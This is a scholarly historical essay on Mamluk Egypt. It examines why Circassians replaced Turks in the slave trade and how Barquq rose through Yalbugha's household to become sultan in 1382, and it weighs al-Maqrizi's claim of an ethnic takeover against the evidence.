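The household bond does poorly on the same test in these years. In 1341 al-Nasir Muhammad's mamluks let Qusun depose their master's son in return for promised rewards. When an amir reproached them, they replied, "We have no master other than Qawsun." About two months later they mutinied against Qusun in the name of the master's house they had betrayed. Levanoni thinks their real demands were almost entirely material. Qusun was their khushdash, and he spent some 600,000 dinars trying to keep the army on his side, but he failed. One of his allies, the governor of Damascus, lost a battle because the other side had bribed his own mamluks. Levanoni chose these examples to show decay, and chroniclers had more reason to record a betrayal than a quiet year of service. Still, money often outweighed both origin and household in the 1340s, so it is risky to conclude that the household was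 the stronger tie just because Hajji's Circassians did not hold together as a people.

The amirs may have had little against Circassians as such. They disliked any group that a sultan raised to be independent of them, and a label such as "Circassian" made its members easy to find. The later career of Hajji's brother Hasan supports this view. During his second reign (1354–1361), Hasan also built up a following against the established amirs, but he chose the freeborn sons of mamluks, explaining that he had never heard of one betraying his master. In 1361 he was overthrown and killed by one of his own amirs, Yalbugha, after whom the Yalbughawiyya were named. Hajji had also looked for dependants outside their father's mamluks and been killed by amirs, but only he had recruited by ethnic origin.

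The amirs' insult, however, was about character, and it resembles the abuse that earlier writers had aimed at non-Turkish mamluks generally. Prejudice against Circassians probably made it easier to expel all of them, including men who had done nothing more than accept a post. It would be much easier to separate dislike of the people from fear of the faction if we knew which masters had bought and freed the exiles, and whether any Circassians kept their places because a powerful amir protected them. The biographies seldom include this information. Van Steenbergen counts 1,430 known amirs and mamluks for the years from 1341 to 1382, of whom only 505 have an entry in any biographical dictionary of the time. Most of the young men whom Hajji had favoured for about a year would not have ranked high enough to get one.

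## Why did Circassians replace Turks in the slave trade?

The trade in Circassian boys continued after Hajji's favourites were exiled in 1347. Within about seventy years Circassians had overtaken Turks among the mamluks, and people from the Caucasus had overtaken Tatars among the slaves of Genoa. The historian Hannah Barker calls this change the Tatar-Circassian shift, using "Tatar" in its European sense for roughly the people Egyptian writers called Turks.

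The Italian evidence matters because the Egyptian evidence is partisan. Chroniclers who resented Barquq had a motive to exaggerate how many Circassians he bought, and a change in how people were labelled could be mistaken for a change in the population. The notaries who recorded slaves in Genoa and Venice had no stake in Cairo's politics. They also used finer labels than the Egyptians, and distinguished Circassians from Zichs, Abkhaz, Alans and Mingrelians (from what is now western Georgia). *The Late Mamlūk Transition of the 1380s* (Latham-Sprinkle 2022) gives the Genoese figures from Barker's data. The last row is the remainder after subtraction.

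| Share of slaves in Genoa | 1360s | 1410s |
|---|---|---|
| Tatar | 90% | 24% |
| Caucasian | 3% | 41% |
| Other | 7% | 35% |

The notaries labelled 43 of 60 Caucasian slaves Circassian. If those 60 are the Caucasians who made up 41% of the sample in the 1410s, the whole sample for that decade is only about 146 people, but the change is much too big to be an accident of sampling. In the table, the Tatar share fell by 66 points and the Caucasian share rose by only 38, so slaves from elsewhere made up the other 28. Competition from Circassians therefore does not fully explain the fall in the supply of Tatars.

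These are shares, though, and the total number of slaves leaving the Black Sea was falling. Barker thinks the number of Caucasians reaching Italy may have risen fairly modestly in the 1380s.

The two markets were also fairly separate. According to Tai's review of Barker's book on the trade, the main ports were Caffa, a Genoese colony in the Crimea, and Tana, which the Golden Horde ruled and Venice managed. Crusade propagandists accused the Genoese of supplying the sultan's army. Barker's conference paper *In the Mouth of the Dragon* argues that the Genoese took part in this trade but did not dominate it, and that Arabic writers describe the dealers in mamluks as mostly Muslims. If different merchants with different customers all began to offer more Caucasians, the cause probably lay around the Black Sea. But Genoese buyers mostly wanted women for domestic work, so their records are a poor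 guide to how many boys reached Cairo. To estimate that, Latham-Sprinkle has to rely on the chronicles and on mamluks' names, which suggest a considerable increase.

### Fewer slaves from the steppe

Between 1359 and 1381 rival claimants fought over the Golden Horde in an intermittent civil war known as the *bulqaq*, or anarchy. The fighting probably didn't cut off the supply of Turks, because nine in ten slaves in the Genoese figures were still Tatars in the 1360s. Barker argues that the war produced captives, and that exports of Tatars fell once it was over. The dates fit well, since Toqtamish reunited the Horde in 1381. But as Barker notes, peace on the steppe explains why dealers had fewer Tatars to sell, not why they replaced them with Circassians.

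Peace may also have reduced the number of families who sold their own children, by then the usual source of Turkish mamluks. *Al-ʿUmari on Enslavement in the Golden Horde*, a translation by Mackenzie King that Barker checked against the Arabic, contains what merchants and other travellers told al-ʿUmari. They describe parents selling children during famines, or when frost and disease among the herds left them unable to pay the ruler's taxes. One merchant, just back in January 1338, had brought boys and girls whose parents needed money because the khan had ordered a campaign against Persia. Another informant said that families usually sold daughters, and sold sons only when forced to. If he was right, any easing of war and taxes would have reduced the supply of boys in particular.

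Slave dealers had a reason to say that parents had sold their children, since owning a sold child was easier to justify than owning one stolen by raiders. But some parents did sell their children. *Acts of Child Sale in the Black Sea* presents fourteenth-century documents of sale and pledge, two of them witnessed by an interpreter of the Venetian court.

A ban on selling children, another proposed cause of the shift, would have directly affected this source. Any such ban had failed by 1404. In that year John, the Dominican archbishop of Sultaniya in Persia, finished a short book on the peoples of the world. *Slave Raiding in Circassia* includes parts of it in Jai Pranav Konuru's translation. John writes that lords in the Tatar lands sold their subjects every day to raise taxes, and that parents there sold their children. A ban might have worked for a few years under a strong khan, but it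 can't explain a change that lasted into the 1410s.

Plague is a weak explanation for the timing. The Black Death reached the Horde in 1346, but Tatars still dominated the Genoese market more than a decade later. The plague probably did not spare the Caucasus either. There is better evidence for the broader claim that generations of war and export had depleted the steppe's population. John describes a country that was being emptied and was scarcely habitable, and he blames wars, the sale of people to pay taxes, and Timur, without mentioning plague. But he was writing after Timur's invasion of 1395, so his description fits the low Tatar share of the 1410s better than it fits the 1380s.

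Latham-Sprinkle adds that the spread of Islam among the Kipchaks may have meant that traders could lawfully enslave fewer of them. This must have worked slowly, since al-Umari's informants knew of steppe Muslims who broke Islamic law in many ways, and John still found many Christians and pagans there two generations later. According to Favereau (2017), in *The Golden Horde and the Mamluks*, slaves, traders and envoys moved between the two states until the middle of the fifteenth century, so Turks became scarcer in Cairo without any break in relations with the country they came from.

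### More slaves from the Caucasus

Barker suggests that Muslim merchants supplying Egypt began loading slaves at ports on the Caucasian coast to avoid the export taxes at Caffa. Latham-Sprinkle finds this plausible but notes that Barker has no direct evidence for it. It would explain why dealers spent more time near Circassia, and perhaps why they paid better prices there. It does less to explain why the Caucasian share also rose in Genoa, and it assumes that captives were available on the coast.

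Barker also considers whether Timur's invasion of 1395 pushed more Circassians into slavery. Latham-Sprinkle objects that Timur's army fought in the central North Caucasus, around modern Piatigorsk and Stavropol, and not in Circassia itself. The invasion also came too late to have started the Italian shift, which was already under way in the 1380s.

Latham-Sprinkle's own explanation starts inside Northwest Caucasian society. It runs as follows:

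1. The Golden Horde had controlled the region since the Mongol invasions of 1238–1240. During the civil war, local nobles became closely tied to Mamai, the strongest commander in the western part of the Horde, and some probably held high rank under him.
2. These nobles were new to power and insecure. They based their rank on their connections with the outside world, which they displayed by wearing and giving away imported cloth and metalwork. Latham-Sprinkle calls this idea "the power of the foreign".
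3. After Toqtamish won in 1381, they lost much of their access to the Horde's markets and to the khan's gifts.
4. Their followers still expected imported goods. The princes, who had grown used to slave raiding during the war, therefore raided peasants and one another more intensively, and sold the captives for luxuries.
5. More Circassians came on to the market just as Barquq became sultan and the supply of Tatars was falling.

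Coins give the best support for the third step. Finds in the region include a hoard of 1,665 silver coins, the newest from 1369–70. Most coins of these years came from mints in the Crimea and on the Don, where Mamai was strong. Archaeologists know of several hundred coins of Mamai's puppet khan Abdallah but only seven of Toqtamish from the entire Northwest Caucasus, although Toqtamish issued a great many. This drop suggests that payments from the Horde had largely stopped, but it doesn't show how the princes responded.

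Latham-Sprinkle's account of their response relies mainly on Interiano, a Genoese traveller who visited about a century later. Interiano reports that princes gave any fine garment to their followers at once and thought all trade dishonourable except the sale of spoils. He says they raided poor peasants and bartered them for fine cloth. Much of this matches nineteenth-century ethnographic accounts and a seventeenth-century Ottoman one, which makes Interiano more credible, but a custom that lasted for centuries does not easily explain a sudden change. The argument depends on raiding having intensified in the 1380s, which no witness measured.

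John, the closest witness in time, says that the Circassians of one village carried off the people of another and immediately sold them to merchants on the coast. He confirms the raiding and the sales, but he says that many villages governed themselves, and he describes the robbers as villagers rather than princes with armed retinues. Johannes Schiltberger, a Bavarian who spent decades as a captive in the East, wrote in about 1427 that Circassians also sold their own children. Princely competition may have driven part of the trade, and poverty and feuds between villages may have driven the rest.

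In the first half of the fourteenth century, al-Umari had already described another source of Circassian slaves. When Circassians, Russians or Alans displeased the khan, he attacked their towns, killed men and sold women and children abroad. Al-Umari reports in the same chapter that these peoples also stole and sold Tatar children. Raiding therefore already went in both directions, and the change late in the century was probably in the balance between the two.

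### The evidence of the graves

The wealth that these princes are supposed to have obtained in exchange for captives survives in their cemeteries. The most famous is at Belorechensk, south of the river Kuban, where Nikolai Veselovskii excavated 84 burial mounds between 1896 and 1907. Almost everything in them was imported, including Venetian and Syrian glass, Chinese and Byzantine silk, Italian gold dishes and a mace from Egypt. Similar cemeteries extend across the Kuban region to the coast. One man lay in a copper coffin covered with brocade. In another grave, a young man wore a gold belt and a hat with a golden finial made to hold three feathers, probably the insignia of a commander of ten thousand in the Horde's army.

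Latham-Sprinkle acknowledges limits to the evidence from these graves. According to Interiano, mourners brought many of the goods as gifts, so a rich grave reflects the community's standing as much as the dead man's fortune. Nobody can show that any particular object was paid for with slaves. Almost all the human remains have disappeared, so archaeologists can't use radiocarbon dating and instead date the cemetery by the style of its contents, to about 1350–1500. That range begins a generation before Toqtamish. The copper coffin probably dates from 1340–1375, so luxuries were reaching Belorechensk well before the princes lost their access through the Horde. The graves are good evidence that a competitive elite wanted foreign goods, but not that raiding increased in the 1380s.

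The timing of two later changes supports the case somewhat. The number of Caucasian slaves in Genoa, and especially in Venice, rose again in the 1450s, and Italian metalwork and textiles seem to have become more common in Kuban graves in the second half of the century.

Some of these nobles also had dealings with Cairo beyond selling slaves. Kertibey, who ruled the principality around Belorechensk, was almost certainly the Kurtubay who travelled to Egypt in the late 1420s. His daughter married the future sultan Jaqmaq. Such nobles claimed foreign ancestry, which set them apart from the peasants they raided, so a prince and a captive from the same valley might not have thought of themselves as one people. But burial customs across the region became much more alike between the thirteenth and fifteenth centuries, and Latham-Sprinkle wonders whether later captives arrived in Egypt with a stronger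 basis for a shared identity than earlier ones.

### Before or after 1382?

Toqtamish became khan in 1381, a year before Barquq took the throne. A boy whom raiders seized because of the new peace would still have been in the barracks or on the ship in 1382, years away from any influence. Latham-Sprinkle's mechanism therefore can't explain where the men who brought Barquq to power came from, and the same objection is even stronger for explanations based on Timur.

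A smaller rise began earlier. Yosef sees an increase in non-Turkish mamluks from the 1360s, and Latham-Sprinkle, using Genoese registers and mamluks' names, likewise finds a moderate rise in enslaved Circassians during the civil war. Boys who arrived in the 1360s would have been grown men by 1382. The rise probably mattered, since an amir could build a Circassian following only if dealers had Circassians to sell. But Caucasians were just 3% of Genoa's slaves in the 1360s, so large numbers were probably not passing through the Black Sea ports. If they were already a much larger share of the boys sold in Cairo, Egyptian buyers were probably choosing them, or the buyers' dealers were using harbours that the Genoese did not.

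Notaries' records from Caffa and mamluks' names both suggest a surge in enslaved Circassians from the 1290s to the 1310s, for reasons nobody has established. The Burji regiment was at its strongest in those years, yet al-Nasir Muhammad broke it in 1310. A large supply of Circassians could strengthen a faction but was not enough to keep it in power. After 1382 the supply grew while a Circassian sultan had more money to spend on mamluks than any other buyer. He and his successors could keep replacing their men with more Circassians for as long as the trade lasted.

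The supply from the Black Sea therefore did more to secure Circassian rule than to create it. Barquq's demand for boys may also have affected the supply by encouraging raiders to take whole families, whose women then went to Italian buyers. That would have raised the Caucasian share in Genoa too, but it would not explain why Tatars became so much scarcer there, so at least that part of the shift must have originated on the steppe. Latham-Sprinkle leaves open whether Barquq bought more Circassians because dealers offered more or because he preferred them, as al-Maqrizi claimed. The Genoese records can't settle this, because they show which slaves were for sale around the Black Sea but not which ones Barquq turned down.

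## How did Barquq rise to the throne?

Barquq came to Egypt in 1363, when a slave merchant sold him to Yalbugha, one of the strongest amirs in Cairo. He became sultan nineteen years later. Power changed hands several times in between, and apart from Sultan Sha'ban, almost everyone who held it had belonged to Yalbugha's household or worked for him.

| Years | Who governed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
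| 1361–1366 | Yalbugha, at first alongside rival amirs | His own amirs and mamluks killed him |
| 1366–1367 | Some of the rebel amirs, then one of them, Asandamur | Sha'ban defeated Asandamur |
| 1367–1377 | Sha'ban | Rebels killed him |
| From 1377 | Aynabak, then Tashtamur | Barquq and Baraka removed them |
| Until June 1380 | Barquq and Baraka | Barquq imprisoned Baraka |
| 1380–1382 | Barquq, in the name of child sultans | Barquq took the throne |

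### Yalbugha's household

Yalbugha had been a mamluk of Sultan Hasan, whom he overthrew in 1361. In February 1366 he defeated the last of his rivals, Taybugha al-Tawil, and governed alone in the name of Sha'ban, Hasan's nephew, who was about thirteen.

Van Steenbergen (2011), in *On the Brink of a New Era*, finds that Yalbugha's followers came from two groups. Some were experienced mamluks who had lost their masters in the purges of the 1340s and 1350s. These veterans were useful to an amir who needed men quickly, and they served Yalbugha although he had not bought and freed them. The others were recruits he had bought himself, 1,500 to 1,800 of them according to the chroniclers. Later writers put his whole following at 3,000 or 3,500.

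People came to call the recruits *ajlab*, "recent imports". They included Barquq and Baraka, his later partner and rival. The few whose biographies survive were born in about 1340, so they were in their twenties when Yalbugha bought them, which was late for a mamluk. Van Steenbergen suggests that Yalbugha bought older recruits and trained them so harshly because he wanted a usable army quickly.

The veterans got most of the rewards. In March 1366, after Taybugha's defeat, Yalbugha made 38 men amirs in one day. Most of those whose origins Van Steenbergen can trace came from other households. Nearly all the recruits were passed over, although many were older than amirs of earlier decades had been when promoted.

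The historian Ibn Khaldun says that Yalbugha beat his mamluks until they lost noses and ears. But Ibn Khaldun came to Cairo years later, his patron was Barquq, and his informant was Altunbugha al-Jubani, one of Yalbugha's former recruits. Two chroniclers who lived through the events, al-Bayruti and Ibn Duqmaq, describe the revolt against Yalbugha without condemning him. The surviving mamluks had reason to remember him as cruel, since some of them had helped to kill him. Van Steenbergen still thinks the complaint was partly true, which seems likely.

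### The killing of Yalbugha

In October 1365 the king of Cyprus had attacked Alexandria. Yalbugha responded by building a hundred warships in less than a year, and on 28 November 1366 he displayed them on the Nile. Ten days later he was hunting near Giza, on the west bank, when a group of his own amirs attacked his camp. He escaped and crossed back to Cairo.

The chroniclers name six leaders of the conspiracy. All six owed their rank to Yalbugha, who had promoted most of them that same year, but only one, Aqbugha al-Ahmadi, is known to have been his own mamluk. Asandamur al-Nasiri, who would profit most, had been a mamluk of Sultan Hasan, as had Yalbugha, so the two were khushdashes. The conspirators had just seen how quickly a change of leadership could raise a man's rank.

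Many of the recruits in the camp joined the rebels. According to al-Maqrizi, when the rebels learned that Yalbugha had escaped, they announced that anyone who wanted him should follow him, and anyone who wanted the sultan should stay. A minority set off after Yalbugha. The rest caught these men, chained them and shared out their belongings. Ibn Taghribirdi says the rebels were terrified that Yalbugha would kill them all if he recovered.

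Levanoni had earlier attributed the revolt to Yalbugha's attempt to restore discipline among mamluks who had grown greedy and used to indulgence. Van Steenbergen objects that the same men had fought for Yalbugha against Taybugha in February, when the training was presumably no gentler. He gives more weight to circumstances. The men had tried and failed to murder Yalbugha, his blockade of the river had stranded them at Giza, and they had the sultan on their side. This seems to explain the timing better, though harsh treatment would still explain why so few of them hesitated.

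Yalbugha kept a following in Cairo, including some of his recruits. He enthroned another Qalawunid prince, whom people mocked as "the sultan of the island" because he held court for one day on an island in the Nile. But a captain gave Sha'ban about thirty ships of the new fleet, and on 12 December the rebels crossed. Yalbugha's amirs left him in groups and his mamluks followed, until fewer than a hundred horsemen remained. After his arrest, some of his mamluks took him out of prison and hacked him to death.

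Van Steenbergen sees a conflict of generations here, between ambitious veterans and frustrated recruits in the household. That explains their motives well, but it doesn't predict who sided with whom in December 1366. Veterans and recruits rebelled together, and others from both groups stood by Yalbugha until he was losing.

### Prison and return

After Yalbugha's death, four amirs, three of them from the original six, took control of appointments and money. Asandamur got rid of his partners in two further clashes, and by June 1367 he governed alone from Yalbugha's old residence. Much of Asandamur's fighting force consisted of Yalbugha's recruits, who had lost their income and prospects when their master died and so hired themselves out.

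Asandamur did not reward them either. Van Steenbergen counts only four men who had really been Yalbugha's mamluks among the 39 promoted on 10 June. One of the four was Inal al-Yusufi, who later revolted against Baraka. The recruits kept looting Cairo, and in October Sha'ban defeated them and Asandamur with the help of townspeople who were tired of the looting.

According to al-Maqrizi, the sultan punished the recruits by drowning some, having a hundred of the leading ones nailed up and cut in two, and banishing the rest to Syria and Aswan. Barquq, Baraka and Altunbugha al-Jubani were among the exiles. The governor of Cairo held them in his house with their hands locked in wood, and gave them nothing when his own lunch arrived. Guards then took them by stages to Karak, where they spent several years in a dark pit in the citadel.

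Al-Nuwayri, who was living in Alexandria at the time, adds that the defeated recruits turned out to be uncircumcised, and therefore Christians. Van Steenbergen doubts the story but takes it as a sign of how much people hated them. The story resembles the abuse that writers had long aimed at non-Turkish mamluks. Even so, the chroniclers Van Steenbergen quotes on the disorders of 1367 generally identify the recruits by their dead master or their recent arrival, not as Circassians.

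After their release, Barquq and his companions went to Damascus and served its governor, Manjak, the kind of old amir Sha'ban now relied on. In 1373 Sha'ban called the survivors of Yalbugha's household back to Cairo. Ibn Khaldun says they were to train the sultan's own mamluks, and al-Maqrizi says they served the sultan's two sons. Yalbugha's training, though brutal, would have suited them to either job.

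Sha'ban probably thought they were harmless by then, since they had no master or high rank and depended on him for their pay. But he kept promoting older men until the last year of his reign, so the capable soldiers he had brought into his household still had the same grievance as in 1366, and most were now in their thirties.

### Sha'ban's fall and the child sultans

In March 1377 Sha'ban set out on the pilgrimage to Mecca. He turned back at Aqaba, and rebels killed him after his return. According to Van Steenbergen, the former recruits played a large part in this because they had turned Sha'ban's supporters against him. The recruits had all had the same master, and since 1373 many had worked together for the sultan's family.

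Aynabak al-Badri, a former close companion of Yalbugha, won the struggle for power. In 1366 he had avoided arrest by sending money to the victorious amirs and offering each of Yalbugha's mamluks 1,000 silver dirhams. Under Aynabak, Barquq became an amir of forty. Barquq then took over the royal stables, below the citadel, and al-Maqrizi says that he stayed there until he became sultan.

The rebels had put Sha'ban's young son Ali on the throne. Ali and his brother Hajji were the last two of the dozen Qalawunids who reigned after 1341. Bauden (2009), in *The Sons of al-Nāṣir Muḥammad and the Politics of Puppets*, notes that historians usually blame these sultans' youth for how easily amirs could depose them.

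Barquq and Baraka worked together against Aynabak, who soon fell, and then against his successor, Tashtamur al-Ala'i, who fell too. The evidence for this comes from Arslan (2025), *Makrîzî’nin Yönetimin Türk Memlüklerinden Çerkez Memlüklerine Geçiş Anlatısı*, a Turkish translation of a chapter by Levanoni with the translator's notes. One note identifies Aynabak and Tashtamur as mamluks of Yalbugha, which would make all four men khushdashes. This is doubtful for Tashtamur, because a man of the same name appears in a list of amirs whom Yalbugha arrested in 1366 as supporters of Taybugha. Unless two amirs shared the name, Tashtamur may have come from the other side.

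Barquq and Baraka had an unusually strong tie. Yalbugha had bought them both, and they had been held in the same prison and had served together in Damascus. Once they had won, they shared the government. Barquq became commander of the army, the office that Yalbugha and Asandamur had held, and Baraka became *amir majlis*, the officer who prepared the sultan's audiences. By the end of 1379 no other amir could match them, but men from the old household could still hope to rise by setting them against each other.

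### Inal's revolt and the quarrel over Aytmish

According to Levanoni, Inal al-Yusufi first urged Barquq to turn on Baraka, and Barquq refused. On 24 Sha'ban 781 (about 5 December 1379) Inal rebelled anyway, apparently hoping to eliminate Baraka and improve his own position under Barquq. Barquq was away when the revolt began. He hurried back to Cairo, defeated Inal with some difficulty and imprisoned him. He then told Baraka what had happened and made a great show of their friendship.

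Inal had offered Barquq the chance to destroy Baraka, and Barquq had turned it down. Levanoni thinks this is the clearest sign that he was not yet trying to do so. She argues that his own forces were weak and that he wanted to become the accepted leader of a broad group of mamluks before he risked a fight. He may also have judged that Inal would be a worse partner than Baraka, since a man who had rebelled against one of his khushdashes could rebel against another.

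Contemporaries disagreed about Inal's origin. Ibn al-Furat, who was in Cairo at the time, calls him a Turk. Ibn Khaldun, who arrived afterwards, calls him a Circassian and a relative of Barquq. Levanoni prefers Ibn Khaldun's account because his friend Altunbugha al-Jubani knew Inal well. Arslan objects in a note that Levanoni dismisses Ibn al-Furat too easily. Ibn al-Furat held no high office, but he came from an established family and was well placed to observe politics.

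If Ibn Khaldun was right, Barquq jailed a kinsman from his own people to keep his alliance with Baraka. If Ibn al-Furat was right, a Turk had tried to promote a Circassian over Baraka. Either way, Inal and Barquq did not take sides by origin. Inal, Barquq and Baraka had all been Yalbugha's mamluks, but that did not hold them together either. Barquq later made Inal governor of Tripoli and then of Aleppo, and early in 1390 he brought him back to Cairo as commander of the army.

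The revolt still damaged the partnership. Baraka believed that Aytmish al-Bijasi, one of Barquq's loyal followers, had been involved, and demanded that Barquq hand him over. Barquq made excuses, because his other followers would have thought less of him for giving Aytmish up. When Baraka persisted, Barquq turned to two respected Sufi shaykhs, Akmal al-Din al-Babarti and Amin al-Din. With their support, Aytmish went to see Baraka on 17 Safar 782 (about 23 May 1380). Baraka could hardly harm a guest whom holy men had vouched for, so he rewarded Aytmish.

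Two days later Baraka repeated his demand. This time Barquq called in the chief judges of the four schools of Sunni law, who proposed returning real authority to the Qalawunid family. Baraka had to accept this as well. Transferring power to a child would have changed little in practice, but the proposal let both men back down without appearing to have lost.

Al-Maqrizi says that Barquq tricked the judges. He also admits that Baraka could not prove anything against Aytmish, which weakens his suggestion that Barquq had started the quarrel. Massoud (2003), in *Al-Maqrizi as a Historian of the Reign of Barquq*, notes that al-Maqrizi's reports of Barquq's rise are consistently negative. Al-Maqrizi also wrote his chronicle after 1417, when he knew the outcome and could easily see a plan behind every move. His reports of the meetings are more useful than his claims about Barquq's motives.

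### The fighting of June 1380

The truce lasted seventeen days. On Monday 11 June an amir warned Barquq that Baraka meant to murder him at Friday prayers. Nobody can now tell whether the plot was real. Barquq acted on the warning at once and caught his opponents unprepared. He arrested three of Baraka's close associates who had come to celebrate the birth of Barquq's son, and sent soldiers to the mosque of Sultan Hasan to shoot at Baraka's house next door.

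Baraka's men were good soldiers and held out for several days. By the third day they were close to defeat, which the historian Ibn Qadi Shuhba blames on the failings of many of Baraka's own mamluks. Barquq had also given Baraka's followers a reason to leave him by generously offering them a choice of governorships outside Egypt. On 14 June Barquq captured Baraka and sent him to prison in Alexandria.

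As in the 1340s and in 1366, a leader's men left once someone else could offer them more. Barquq could do so because, as commander of the army, he decided appointments in Ali's name.

Some of Baraka's own mamluks were more faithful. Around 5 October 1380, when news of his death in prison reached Cairo, they prepared to revolt. Barquq sent the amir Yunus al-Nawruzi to Alexandria, where he had the grave opened. The body showed signs of violence, and whoever buried it had neither washed nor shrouded it, as Islamic custom requires. Baraka received a proper funeral. Barquq's government blamed the governor of Alexandria, Khalil ibn Arram, and brought him to Cairo. He protested that he had followed Barquq's explicit orders, but nobody in power listened. Baraka's mamluks were allowed to tear him to pieces.

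Ibn Arram was probably telling the truth, though he had good reason to lie. As governor of Alexandria, he gained nothing by murdering so important a prisoner, while Barquq gained a great deal. Barquq's response also shows how much he still feared the prisoner's men, some of whom he had already taken into his own service. He could kill their master safely only if he could give them someone else to punish.

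### The throne

For the next two years Barquq governed without an equal partner. Ali died in 1381, and his younger brother Hajji succeeded him. In November 1382 Barquq deposed Hajji, who was still a boy, and became sultan under the title al-Malik al-Zahir.

Barquq first rose through Yalbugha's old household, which gave him allies in 1377, but he took the throne as commander, with the power to give and withhold posts. Levanoni describes a similar route for most of the amirs who made themselves sultan between 1250 and 1310. Barquq did not owe this last step to his khushdashes as a body; by then he had fought several of them, and one was dead.

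By taking the title, Barquq also removed the weakness that had ruined Yalbugha. As long as a Qalawunid sat on the throne, a rival amir could seize him and claim to be loyal, as the rebels at Giza had done with Sha'ban. Van Steenbergen argues that Barquq wanted to replace the Qalawunids with a royal household centred on his own sons and mamluks. He therefore sees Barquq as trying to restore an old kind of rule more than to begin a new one. Barquq's sons succeeded him, and his family held the throne until 1412, with one short interruption. But Barquq had let Hajji live, and when a revolt drove Barquq from Cairo in 1389, the rebels brought Hajji back as sultan.

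## Was the change of 1382 an ethnic takeover?

The historian al-Maqrizi thought it was an ethnic takeover. In his chronicle, the *Kitab al-Suluk*, he dates the end of Turkish rule to Baraka's defeat in June 1380, two years before Barquq became sultan. The Turkish government, he writes, "came to an end completely", and its leading men were pursued, executed, banished or imprisoned. He adds that the Circassians had expected this, and had been telling one another that a great civil war would break out and die down, and that another would follow in which they would defeat the Turks and rule them. By the time of Inal's revolt at the end of 1379, he says, Circassians of every rank were repeating this openly and without shame.

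An ethnic takeover could mean that a Circassian party planned to seize the state from the Turks, or that one Circassian won power by ordinary means and then favoured his own people. Al-Maqrizi accuses Barquq's side of both, in different places, but the evidence against the first charge is much stronger than the evidence against the second.

### Al-Maqrizi as a witness

Al-Maqrizi was writing more than thirty years after Barquq took the throne, and the prophecy he reports matches events in every detail, so someone who already knew the outcome probably invented it.

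Al-Maqrizi also disliked Barquq. He blamed the sultan for making bribery, the sexual use of young mamluks and a slump in the markets notorious. He tells of a scholar who dreamed that a monkey climbed into the pulpit of a Cairo mosque, preached the Friday sermon and had begun to lead the prayer when people pulled it down. Al-Maqrizi explains that the monkey stood for Barquq. His pupil Ibn Taghribirdi objected that the bribery and the sexual vice were much older than Barquq, and accused his teacher of inconsistency.

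Massoud counted 43 hostile remarks about Barquq in al-Maqrizi's chronicle for 1376 to 1389 and only 8 for 1390 to 1399. This makes it less likely that al-Maqrizi rewrote the whole story from hindsight, because a settled hatred in 1417 should have affected his account of both periods. Ibn Taghribirdi's explanation was that Barquq befriended al-Maqrizi during the second reign and that al-Maqrizi forgot to correct what he had already written. Massoud doubts this, partly because al-Maqrizi was very young during the earlier years and partly because Ibn Taghribirdi enjoyed pointing out his teacher's mistakes. He suggests instead that al-Maqrizi either worked from notes he had begun to take early on or copied another chronicle for the first reign, though he admits that both suggestions are conjecture. If either is right, the talk of a Circassian plot may go back to Barquq's own time, but it would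 still be rumour from an unnamed source.

Most of the 43 remarks have little to do with Circassians. Al-Maqrizi came from a family of scholars, and the rise of men he considered low angered him most. When the rebels who had killed Sultan Sha'ban handed out ranks in 1378, he complained that recruits nobody had heard of the day before were living like kings. He also resented common people who supported Barquq, officials who bought their posts and soldiers who were rude to judges. He made similar complaints about the upstart mamluks of 1366, when there was no Circassian government to blame. His anger at Barquq therefore does not depend on Barquq's origin, although he also wrote harshly about Circassians.

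Scholars dispute how harshly al-Maqrizi judged the Circassians. Levanoni quotes a passage in which he compares the mamluks of his day unfavourably with monkeys, mice and wolves, and she reads it as contempt for the Circassians as a people. Her translator, Arslan, replies in a note that al-Maqrizi is describing the decay of the mamluk system. Just before this passage, al-Maqrizi complains that Barquq, in his second reign, let mamluks live in the city and marry local women. Arslan seems right about the purpose of the passage, but nearly all the new mamluks around al-Maqrizi were Circassians, and his readers would have known whom he meant.

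Other chroniclers repeat parts of al-Maqrizi's account, which can make it look better supported than it is. Massoud finds that Ibn Qadi Shuhba and the later historian Ibn Iyas both copied the sentences on the end of the Turkish state almost word for word, without naming him. Both left out the Circassians' prophecy, perhaps because they didn't believe it or weren't interested in it.

An incident of August 1377 is better evidence that contemporaries saw Barquq's rise in ethnic terms. The government accused the mamluks of a dead amir, Uljay al-Yusufi, of plotting against Barquq, and locked them up in a prison for common criminals. Al-Maqrizi was shocked that this happened to Turks, whom he calls the foundation of the state. Ibn Qadi Shuhba also writes that the Turks suffered a great humiliation, while Ibn Hajar mentions the humiliation but not the prisoners' origin. Ibn Iyas, who was born decades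 after Barquq's death, turned the incident into the first public appearance of the Circassian regime. But Barquq still shared power with Baraka in 1377. The prisoners had also all belonged to one master, so Barquq would have arrested the same men if he had wanted to break up Uljay's household.

### What happened to Baraka's amirs

Levanoni checks al-Maqrizi's charge against what Barquq did after he had won. A few days after the fighting, Barquq reviewed Baraka's mamluks and took those he wanted into his own service. He had jailed many of Baraka's amirs, but at the end of August 1380 he released all except Baraka himself, Baydamur al-Khwarazmi, Qara Demurdash and Yalbugha al-Nasiri (not the Yalbugha who had owned Barquq). He later had the young sultan free everyone except Baraka. Levanoni also traces the careers of the jailed amirs, of Baraka's other amirs, and of the amirs who held office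 under Barquq as sultan.

| Group | Number of amirs | Turks among them |
|---|---|---|
| Jailed after the fighting of June 1380 | 28 | not given |
| Jailed, then appointed to important posts | 16 | at least 5, and one Turcoman |
| Baraka's men not listed as jailed, given posts by Barquq | 9 | 6 |
| Served during Barquq's years as sultan, 1382–1399 | not given | about 100 |

The posts were good. Of the sixteen, eleven stayed in Egypt and five went to Syria. Four of those in Egypt became or remained amirs of a hundred. The nine others included three amirs of a hundred, four amirs of forty and the governor of Safed in Palestine.

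These figures refute al-Maqrizi's statement that Turkish power ended completely in 1380. Barquq gave posts to at least eleven Turks soon after defeating the faction they had belonged to. The figures also fit poorly with the idea that he planned to master the Turks, since he would hardly have given commands of a hundred horsemen to men he meant to subdue.

Levanoni's published numbers can't show whether Barquq treated Turks and Circassians alike, because they don't include how many of the 28 prisoners were Turks. If 14 were, he reappointed five of the 14 Turks and 11 of the 14 others, which would be clear discrimination. If only seven were, he reappointed five of the seven Turks and 11 of the 21 others, so the Turks did better than average. It would also help to know what happened to the twelve who received nothing.

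The date matters too, because in 1380 Barquq was still one amir among several, with few men of his own, and he had good reason to win over his enemies' followers whatever he thought of them. Al-Maqrizi interpreted such leniency more darkly. Reporting the arrest of another amir in 1391, he says that Barquq "is patient with his enemies" and waits until they commit some offence for which he can punish them. Only a record of how long the reappointed men kept their posts could have changed his mind.

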